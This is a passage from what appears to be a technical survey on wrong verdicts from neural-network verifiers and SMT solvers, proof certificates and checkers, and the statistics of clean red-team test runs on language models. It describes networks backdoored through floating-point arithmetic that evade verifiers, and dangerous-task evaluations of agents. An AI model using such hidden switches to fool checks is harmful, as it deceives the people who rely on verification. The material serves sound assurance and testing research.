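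Exposing a wrong "holds" normally takes a counterexample, and on the hardest problems nobody has one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks whose violations they knew in advance. For each network they picked ten random inputs and, for each input, a point near the edge of the surrounding region that they wanted the network to misclassify. They trained the network towards two conflicting goals, misclassifying these points by a narrow margin and correctly classifying everything an attack could find nearby. They then ran much stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts, and discarded every problem in which an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden violations in 26 small networks.

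Any "holds" verdict on these 206 problems is wrong. The table gives the number of these wrong verdicts for each verifier, calculated from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for each network.

| Verifier | Wrong "holds" verdicts | Kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformer |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
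| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average at each position. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. In these networks it didn't, and the library produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Until then, an engineer who ran both verifiers as a cross-check, splitting on neurons, would have seen them agree on all ten wrong verdicts.

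The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it exchanges data with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou returned "holds" for every problem in a set of vision transformers, and no other tool could find a violation. Those results later turned out to be unsound too. The zeros for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are encouraging, but neither tool could process the vision transformers, which account for 20 of the 206 problems.

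Tools also give wrong answers in the contest. For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted how many of each tool's answers were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Incorrect or no valid counterexample | Correct | Share of answers at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 0.9% |
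| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 0.03% |

The other five tools, including the AI-coded Vibecheck, had no such answers.

These counts combine wrong "holds" verdicts, which hide violations, with "violated" verdicts that lack a valid counterexample, which anyone can test and reject. Agate, an early prototype by a single developer, received credit for 254 proofs and no violations, so many of its 955 faulty answers may be of the second, harmless kind. The counts also leave out any wrong "holds" that no other tool refuted. The SAT ReLU problems could help reveal such errors, because their designer generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, and so knows every right answer. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers in future contests.

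### Bugs in SMT solvers

SMT solvers have had more users and more testing than neural network verifiers, but fuzzers still find bugs in them. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) tested Z3 and cvc5 on about ten million formulas. Its fuzzer takes formulas that previously exposed bugs, replaces parts of them with newly generated terms and compares the solvers' answers. The paper reported 45 bugs, and the solvers' developers confirmed 43 of them. Three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old.

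Most of these bugs wouldn't mislead someone checking a safety property. Thirty-five were crashes, which amount to "unknown". In another six, the solver correctly answered "sat" but gave values that didn't satisfy the formula, which a user can discover by trying them. Only four were soundness bugs, where a solver gave the wrong answer. A wrong "sat" is a false alarm, which a user can also expose by trying the values. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports 20 bugs in each of the two solvers from a six-month campaign. It describes a wrong "sat" from Z3 on a formula that mixed integers with the cosine function.

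A wrong "unsat" is the dangerous case. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found one in Z3 under its default settings. The formula asks for a set B with these properties:

- B contains only numbers from 0 to 3.
- B contains 0.
- The union of B with itself has four elements.

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but Z3 returned "unsat". If the formula had described an attack, Z3 would have wrongly reported that the attack was impossible.

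### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about a deployed network if it reasons about exact numbers. The common double-precision format stores 53 significant binary digits, but 2^53 + 1 needs 54. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which a computer working from left to right evaluates as 0. If the order is 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it gets 1.

An attacker can use this difference as a hidden switch. Suppose a network computes d = 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 and adds 10 × ReLU(0.5 − d) to the score of a wrong class. In exact arithmetic, d is 1 and the network adds nothing. On a computer that works from left to right, d is 0 and the network adds 5, which may be enough to change its answer. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't detect the switch. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors that depend on the precision or order of the arithmetic,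 and every verifier they tested missed at least two of them.

Rounding matters much less in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that calculates a constant L for each network, such that moving the input by a distance ε can reduce the top class's lead over a rival by at most L × ε. The certifier declares an image robust if the lead is larger than L × ε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, a lead of 2 is enough because the loss is at most 1.5. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so its own rounding can't cause an error. The networks, however, run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

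Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances researchers normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no violation around any certified test image.

Murray then changed the networks as a malicious supplier could. In the classifier for handwritten digits, the change added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the calculation loses detail that the later subtraction can't restore. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found violations for 24 of these at the usual distance. The same change with larger constants produced 204 false certificates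 for a classifier of clothing images and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher because the search was incomplete.

A developer who trained the network can therefore worry less about rounding than one who downloaded it from a stranger. Murray's certifier protects both developers. It calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires the lead to be large enough to cover that as well. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and took only milliseconds per image. The extra requirement eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost.

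The neural network contest had the same problem with counterexamples. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers published results both with and without a small tolerance, and the fifth and sixth places swapped between the two.

A tolerance can force the contest to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. Suppose an output must stay below 0.6 and its true maximum is 0.59995. One tool proves the property, and another submits an input where the output is 0.59995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both results would be valid. This is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs and don't let a counterexample that depends on the output tolerance overturn a proof.

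The new rule makes the scoring consistent, but it doesn't show what happens on other machines. The organisers' reference calculation also rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may change with how the network runs. An engineer can avoid such cases by proving a stricter limit, such as 0.599 instead of 0.6. This works only if rounding can't move the output by more than 0.001, which someone has to show separately.

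### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Even exact, bug-free reasoning gives a wrong verdict if the tool misreads the question. Philipp found this fault in Sundance, a new SMT solver that produces a proof with each "unsat". SMT scripts can add assumptions temporarily, using one command to open a scope and another to close it and discard everything added inside. Suppose an engineer writes a script that does the following:

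1. Describe how a train moves.
2. Open a scope, add the assumption that the brakes work, and close the scope.
3. Ask whether the train can pass a red signal.

If the train can pass the signal when its brakes fail, the right answer is "sat". Sundance ignores the commands that open and close scopes and puts every assumption into one problem. It would therefore assume that the brakes work, answer "unsat" and supply a proof. Philipp's proof checker correctly accepted a proof of this kind, because the proof was valid for the problem that Sundance had solved. To catch the error, a checker must read the original script and confirm that every assumption in the proof was in force when the engineer asked the question, as Philipp's checkers for SMT proofs do.

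Program verifiers have more opportunities for such errors because they translate whole programs into formulas. Philipp used Verus, which checks Rust programs by sending queries to Z3, and knows of three bugs in the version used. Each bug lets Verus accept a false claim about what a program does. In all three cases, Z3's "unsat" and the certificate are correct, because the mistake happens before Verus writes the query.

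Neural network verifiers also have to parse their input files correctly. The contest's original file format had no precise grammar and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers in several programming languages.

### Checking a proof step by step

A certificate for "unsat" lists the steps that lead to a contradiction. Philipp explains a common format, LRAT, with the same four clauses that WalkSAT could never settle. The solver adds two more clauses, each with a hint listing the earlier clauses that justify it.

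| Number | Clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | | |
| 2 | x or not y | | |
| 3 | not x or y | | |
| 4 | not x or not y | | |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assume x is false. Clause 1 forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can make it true. Deriving it shows that the four original clauses have no solution.

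Each hint gives the clauses in the order the checker needs them, so the checker never has to search. It can therefore be a small program, even if the solver is huge and made millions of guesses. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so its checkers have to find the relevant clauses.

A checker rejects a false proof at a particular step. Without clause 4, the formula has a solution in which x and y are both true. A solver that wrongly answered "unsat" might still write step 6, with the hint 5, 3. The checker would set x and y to true, find that no clause had become false, and reject the proof.

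SMT proofs also need steps for arithmetic, functions and quantifiers. Philipp extended Z3 to write these steps out. If Z3 can't justify a step, it marks a hole in the proof, and the checkers reject any proof that depends on a hole.

### What the checkers accepted and which tools were faulty

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs in Philipp's project. Philipp reviewed the specifications but not the code. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote one checker in Isabelle, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. They proved that both checkers accept a certificate only if the claim is true.

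The project certified all 3,726 SMT queries from 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker for machine arithmetic handled the other 16. Checking took about 22 minutes, slightly less than the 23 minutes Verus had needed to verify the packages. That is a modest amount of extra time for no longer having to trust Z3's answers. But 3,533 of the queries came from verifying the project's own checkers and the rest from small examples, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on other code. The checkers don't yet support queries about strings or arrays, for example.

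In separate tests, the project found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers:

| Tool | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | SMT solver | wrong "unsat" on finite sets, and on integer division under two unusual settings |
| Boolector, Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | solvers for machine arithmetic | wrong "unsat" after misreading definitions made in parallel |
| Sundance | SMT solver | proof of a different problem |
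| clasp | solver for rule-based problems | "no solution" for a problem with two, and a wrong optimum |
| lrat-check | proof checker | accepts an empty clause whose hint leads to no contradiction |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | proof checker | accepts a clause that is always true as grounds for fixing a value |
| drat-trim | proof checker | reads −010 as −8 |

The fault in lrat-check defeats the purpose of a certificate. The clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" have a solution, since both are true whenever y is. Yet lrat-check accepted an incorrect proof that they have none, because it didn't check that the last step ended in a contradiction. Philipp's comparison tests produced 229 cases of this kind. A solver with a bug and a checker with this fault could together certify that a system has no violation when it does.

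Philipp reported most of the errors on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both errors in clasp, and Z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. None of the solver errors affected the 3,726 certified queries.

### Proofs from neural network verifiers

Most "holds" verdicts from neural network verifiers have no certificate, even though a verifier can have more than 20,000 lines of code, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs either, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

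*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to add proofs to Marabou. The certificate is a tree of the verifier's case splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. The checker multiplies the linear conditions that hold in the branch by these multipliers, adds them up and confirms that the result rules out a violation. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions cannot all be true.

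The small network from the discussion of relaxations shows how this works. Its output was y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), and the property was that y is at most 0.6 for x from −1 to 1. Let a be the value of the first ReLU and b the value of the second, so y = a − 2b. A ReLU is never below 0 and never below its input, so b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. A certificate needs two branches:

| Branch | Combination | Result |
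|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, so a = 0 | 2 × (b ≥ 0) | 2b ≥ 0, so y = −2b ≤ 0 |
| x ≥ 0, so a = x | 1 × (b ≥ 0) + 1 × (b ≥ x − 0.5) | 2b ≥ x − 0.5, so y = x − 2b ≤ 0.5 |

The checker confirms that the branches cover every x and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

Real proofs are much larger. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends mainly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This growth may be unavoidable. The 2022 paper notes that if every "holds" verdict had a reasonably short proof, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem in computer science.

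Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured proof size, memory use and checking time on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between drones, each with only 300 neurons. The proofs contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average, and 57 of the 180 runs used up their 16 gigabytes of memory. Many of the lists proved intermediate results that the final argument never used. Removing these reduced the average to about 59,000. After this change, no run ran out of memory, and Marabou proved 107 properties instead of 82, although 29 runs timed out. The average time to check a proof fell from 66 seconds to 9.

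Across six sets of networks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. For one set of image classifiers, checking an unreduced proof took 27 minutes on average, longer than the 21 minutes Marabou took to reach its verdict. Isac and colleagues used every set of contest problems that Marabou could reasonably handle while producing proofs. These networks were all far smaller than VGG16, for which α,β-CROWN's "holds" verdicts still have to be taken on trust.

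Checking proofs has exposed errors. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that learns clauses as SAT solvers do and passes its proofs to an independent checker called Carcara. The checker found invalid proofs behind two "holds" verdicts. In another case, the verifier returned "holds" where Marabou had found a violation. The verifier's proof contained holes, so a user who accepted such proofs would have accepted the wrong verdict.

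### What remains after the proof has been checked

A certificate for a neural network usually describes the network as computed with exact numbers. It protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not against rounding in the deployed network. For Murray's altered classifiers, the certifier's calculations were right, but some of its certificates were still false for the network as it ran. Certificates also don't protect against other differences between a system and its description. A proof about a train's braking assumes the stopping distance that the engineer wrote down, and checking the proof won't reveal that wet rails have made the real distance longer.

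The specification can also be too weak. The specification for Philipp's LRAT checkers requires that a formula has no solution whenever a checker accepts the proof. A checker could meet this requirement and still secretly copy its input to an outsider, or reject valid proofs when it receives a hidden signal. Even published standards contain mistakes. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in one definition in the SMT-LIB standard, and another definition that, taken literally, disagrees with Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

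Checking a proof still requires trusting the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that certificates make it possible to verify a simple checker instead of a complex verifier. This is an improvement, but Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself, so the two could share a fault. Independent checkers reduce that risk.

Even when a checker has been proved correct, some of the software around it must be trusted without proof. In an early version of Philipp's LRAT checker, swapping the commands for accepting and rejecting produced a program that still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents later extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, but not the code that prints it. The compilers, Isabelle's core and the programs that read the input files must also be trusted, and Philipp lists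 them alongside the results.

The programs that read the input caused the most serious failure. A reviewing agent constructed a symbol that two of them interpreted differently, and the system certified a false query even though the agents' own tests had all passed. After the repair, the agents compared the two programs on two million generated inputs and found no more differences. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the programs interpret input the same way.

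## What clean random tests show about rare failures

Philipp's agents compared two input-reading programs on two million generated inputs and found no differences. If those inputs were independent random draws, we can be 95% confident that the programs disagree on at most about 1.5 in every million inputs of that kind. The same calculation works for any set of random tests without a failure, whether the system is a file reader, an autopilot or a language model.

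### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester draws n uses at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

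*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact bounds for two sets of language model tests, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and a subset of SafetyBench (2,100 multiple-choice questions).

| Clean tests | 3/n | Exact bound | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 139,108 |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 5,744 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 1,426 |

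A developer who wants to limit the expected number of failures in a million uses to one needs about three million clean tests.

The 95% describes the test, not the system. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test runs would find no failures.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to word such a result. An evaluation procedure made no false admissions on 20 components, so its false admission rate is bounded at 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper claims only "bounded false admission under this sampling frame" and explicitly does not claim that the procedure has no false positives.

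A tester doesn't have to fix n in advance, as long as the run ends at the first failure. The bound is wrong only if the run is still clean when 3/n drops below the true failure rate, which happens at most 5% of the time, whenever the tester decides to stop. But a tester who patches the system after each failure and restarts the count will eventually get 520 clean tests in a row, even if none of the patches works. If the failure rate stays at 1%, about one run in 186 reaches 520 clean tests.

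### Failures that the grader misses

The rule of three assumes that the grader, the person or program that judges the outputs, catches every failure. If the grader catches only a fraction s of failures, the tests reveal failures at a rate of s × p, where p is the true failure rate. The rule then bounds s × p, so the bound on p is 1/s times as high. If the grader misses half the failures, 520 clean tests show only that the failure rate is at most 1.15%.

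Testers can estimate s by giving the grader outputs known to be bad. Suppose they give it 20 and it catches them all. By the calculation above, it could still miss 13.9% of such outputs, so s could be as low as 0.861, which raises the bound for 520 tests from 0.57% to 0.67%. This figure combines two 95% bounds, so we can guarantee only 90% confidence in it. It also assumes that unknown failures are as easy to spot as the 20 known ones, which is doubtful because people have already spotted the known ones.

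Kaur points out that a stricter grader, which also flags borderline outputs, can make a rare kind of failure practical to test for because the counted event becomes more common. A clean run then gives more information about borderline outputs, but it gives more about serious failures only if the tester knows how often a borderline output turns into one.

### How far a clean run should change a belief

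A clean run is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Let p_u be the failure rate of an unsafe system and p_s the lower rate of an acceptable one. The probability of a clean run on the unsafe system, divided by its probability on the acceptable one, is

Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. The table shows how 520 clean tests change the view of a tester who initially gives a 50% probability that it is unsafe, when the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe one.

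| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Λ | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean run is therefore strong evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe system passes every test:

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
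|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

How small Λ needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a Λ of 0.01, which takes 915 clean tests if the unsafe rate is 1% but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

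If 100,000 tests are the most that anyone can run, a clean run can't halve the odds that a failure exists if its rate is below ln 2 / (0.5 × 100,000), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for failures rarer than this. The limit isn't sharp, since a clean run of this size still lowers the probability from 50% to 38% at a rate of 1 in 100,000, though only to 49% at one in a million.

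Seeing only one failure in many tests can be evidence that a system's failure rate is lower. In 520 tests, a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. If the two rates were considered equally likely before testing, a single failure lowers the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 13%. It still disproves any claim that the system never fails.

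### Related tests count for less

These calculations treat the tests as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template.

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 26 families of 20, with ρ = 0.1. The divisor is then 2.9, so the prompts count as about 179 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.57% to 1.7%. If the model treated all the prompts in a family identically, ρ would be 1, and the prompts would count as 26 tests, with a bound of 10.9%.

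Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the exact formula is only a rough method, because the correction describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. A better method gives each family its own failure rate. With the usual model of this kind, the beta-binomial, the bound in the example is about 1.1%, which is lower than the rough figure but still nearly twice the bound for independent tests.

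Repeated attempts at the same task are an extreme case of related tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counts tasks, each with 30 attempts, while in Google's Gemini report the number of attempts varies by task from 5 to 30. A reader can't simply use any of these counts as n in the rule of three. A reported "0%" may also be rounded, so without the number of tests a reader can't tell whether there were any failures.

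Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The developer sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts produced such a response. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

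### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

The target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft systems is usually less than one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this target isn't too strict. If a system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

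By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes three billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a Bayesian calculation. If the failure rate is constant and the observer starts with no opinion about it, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing survives another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours of random testing without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing.

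Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the wait for a rare failure enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

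Fixing bugs as they appear brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli estimate that one small program would reach the reliability target after 17 bug fixes. Finding the last of these bugs would take about 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and testing ran 1,000 times faster than that.

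Engineers can also run three separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as about 1%. Experiments have found that separately written versions do share failures, partly because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle. To show that joint failures are rare enough, an engineer would face the original problem of measuring failures at such tiny rates.

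In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that cheap computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget.

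### The reply from conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows one exception, when the assessor begins with strong and well-founded beliefs about the system. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this exception but has the assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this software has no dangerous faults". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then reports the most pessimistic result from all the complete sets of prior beliefs that fit this statement.

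Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to software that may have no faults at all. Let P be the assessor's probability that it has none, and let q be its failure rate if it has some. After a clean uses, the probability that the next b uses are also clean is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(a+b)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^a).

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. That value is in the middle of the range, because a very high q would almost certainly have caused a failure already and a very low q would be unlikely to cause one later. If a and b are equal, the lowest probability is 83% when P is 50% and 97% when P is 90%. An observer with no prior opinion would get only 50% from the same clean record.

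For an aircraft, 90% confidence that the software has no catastrophic faults gives at least 90% confidence that it will cause no catastrophe during the life of the whole fleet, without a billion hours of testing. But as the future period gets longer, the guaranteed confidence falls back towards P, the assessor's confidence before testing that the software has no faults, so testing adds little to a prediction that extends far beyond the test. A single failure during testing reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the software then certainly has a fault and the assessor has stated no belief about how often it causes failures.

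The reply therefore depends on how well P can be justified. A checked proof is an obvious source of confidence, but it may describe the wrong system. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, 90% is a judgement that a reviewer can reasonably dispute.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much an assessor's prior confidence matters for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million of those miles, while one who is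 only 10% confident needs 476 million. Neither assessor can ever conclude from more driving that the car is over 100 times safer, because neither has stated any belief about fatality rates that low.

A starting belief that seems neutral can also supply much of the confidence drawn from clean tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how many clean uses justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor uses conservative inference and keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the answer is between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where the ranges meet. Most of the confidence after 4,602 clean uses therefore came from assuming that the probability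 was spread evenly within each range.

Salako and Muhammad also discuss what to do after a failure and a repair. The cautious approach is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the equally-likely prior, one failure raises the required number of uses from 4,602 to 9,229. They also note that small departures from independence can greatly affect the results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops a version of the method that doesn't assume independence.

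### When the tests differ from use

These bounds apply only to uses like the ones tested. Kaur points out that clean tests are compatible with a failure rate near 100% if every failure lies in a region that users reach constantly but the tests almost never reach. Philipp's input-reading programs had a fault of this kind before they were repaired, and the agents' own tests missed it.

A tester can extend the bound from tests to use by assuming that no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the tests. With c = 10, the bound from 520 clean tests rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. If users make a kind of request that the tests never include, no finite c is large enough. A modest c is also too small when there are attackers, because they look for weak spots and then use them repeatedly.

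Kaur compared the harmful test prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real messages. This shows that the test prompts don't represent ordinary conversation, though their designers never meant them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

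Zhao and colleagues calculate how much extra testing is needed when an assessor has a modest doubt about whether results transfer. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough for the assessor with 90% prior confidence, and its company wants to operate it in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe there, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a software update in the same city.

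A failed attempt can also have different consequences in use than in testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. Evaluators often divide the task into steps and start the agent at each step from a prepared state. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures still allow a success rate as high as about 8.8% per step.

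If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to get four steps right in a row. The chance of that on any one pass is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000, and the agent can make 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing could exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in use than it did from the prepared states, whatever it has learned along the way, and the tests don't check this.

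### Forecasting failures that the tests didn't reach

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to get more information from each test. For every prompt they estimate an elicitation probability, the probability that the model gives a bad output. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts:

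1. Convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n to forecast the highest probability among n prompts.

They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that describes the extremes of many kinds of data. The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

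| Prompts | Highest probability of a bad output | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. The tester could then use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.3% on the average failure rate, but wouldn't learn that a larger set probably contains a prompt that produces a failure one time in ten.

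Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's internal probabilities without sampling. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

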